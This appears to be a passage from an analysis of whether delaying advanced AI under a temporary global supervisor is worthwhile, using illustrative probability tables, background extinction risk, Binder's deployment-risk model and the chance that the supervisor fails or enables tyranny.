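The left side multiplies the chances of three things that all have to go right: the supervisor does its job and leaves, civilisation survives the wait, and the transition then succeeds. The figures in this table are only illustrations:

| p₁ | p₂ | h | T | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 200 years | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 20 years | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 20 years | 0.85 |
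| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 20 years | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 200 years | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 200 years | No value is enough |

A shorter delay looks better if researchers learn as much in 20 years as in 200. If they learn less, p₂ is lower after 20 years, and with the other figures as in the first row, the shorter delay is still better only if p₂ has reached about 0.75 by then. The required q also depends heavily on p₁. When p₁ is 0.1, even a supervisor that will probably fail is worth trying.

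The last row applies if the supervisor does nothing about other dangers. An AI Nanny that also prevented engineered plagues would lower h, one advantage over a supervisor limited to chips. Binder (2021) weighs the same two kinds of risk in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. According to Bostrom's summary of the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly background risk. With a 0.9 chance of success and h at 0.001, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.0009. Binder adds that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity.

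The formula treats q as independent of the length of the delay, but a longer mandate gives the supervisor more time to go wrong. If it had a 0.2 percent chance each year of failing permanently, its chance of lasting 200 years would be about 67 percent. That is just below the 68 percent in the first row, so the delay would not be worthwhile even if the launch were certain to succeed. The supervisor's chance of lasting 20 years would be 96 percent.

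The formula also gives every failure a value of zero. That is too low if the attempt merely produces no supervisor, because people could still hope for a good transition without one, and too high if the supervisor is used to maintain a permanent tyranny, which could be worse than extinction. Suppose that a good transition is worth 1, extinction 0 and such a tyranny −1. If half of all supervisor failures led to tyranny, the q needed for a 200-year delay would rise from 0.68 to about 0.81, and if all of them did, to about 0.86. An unsupervised race could also end in tyranny, which would lower the required q again.
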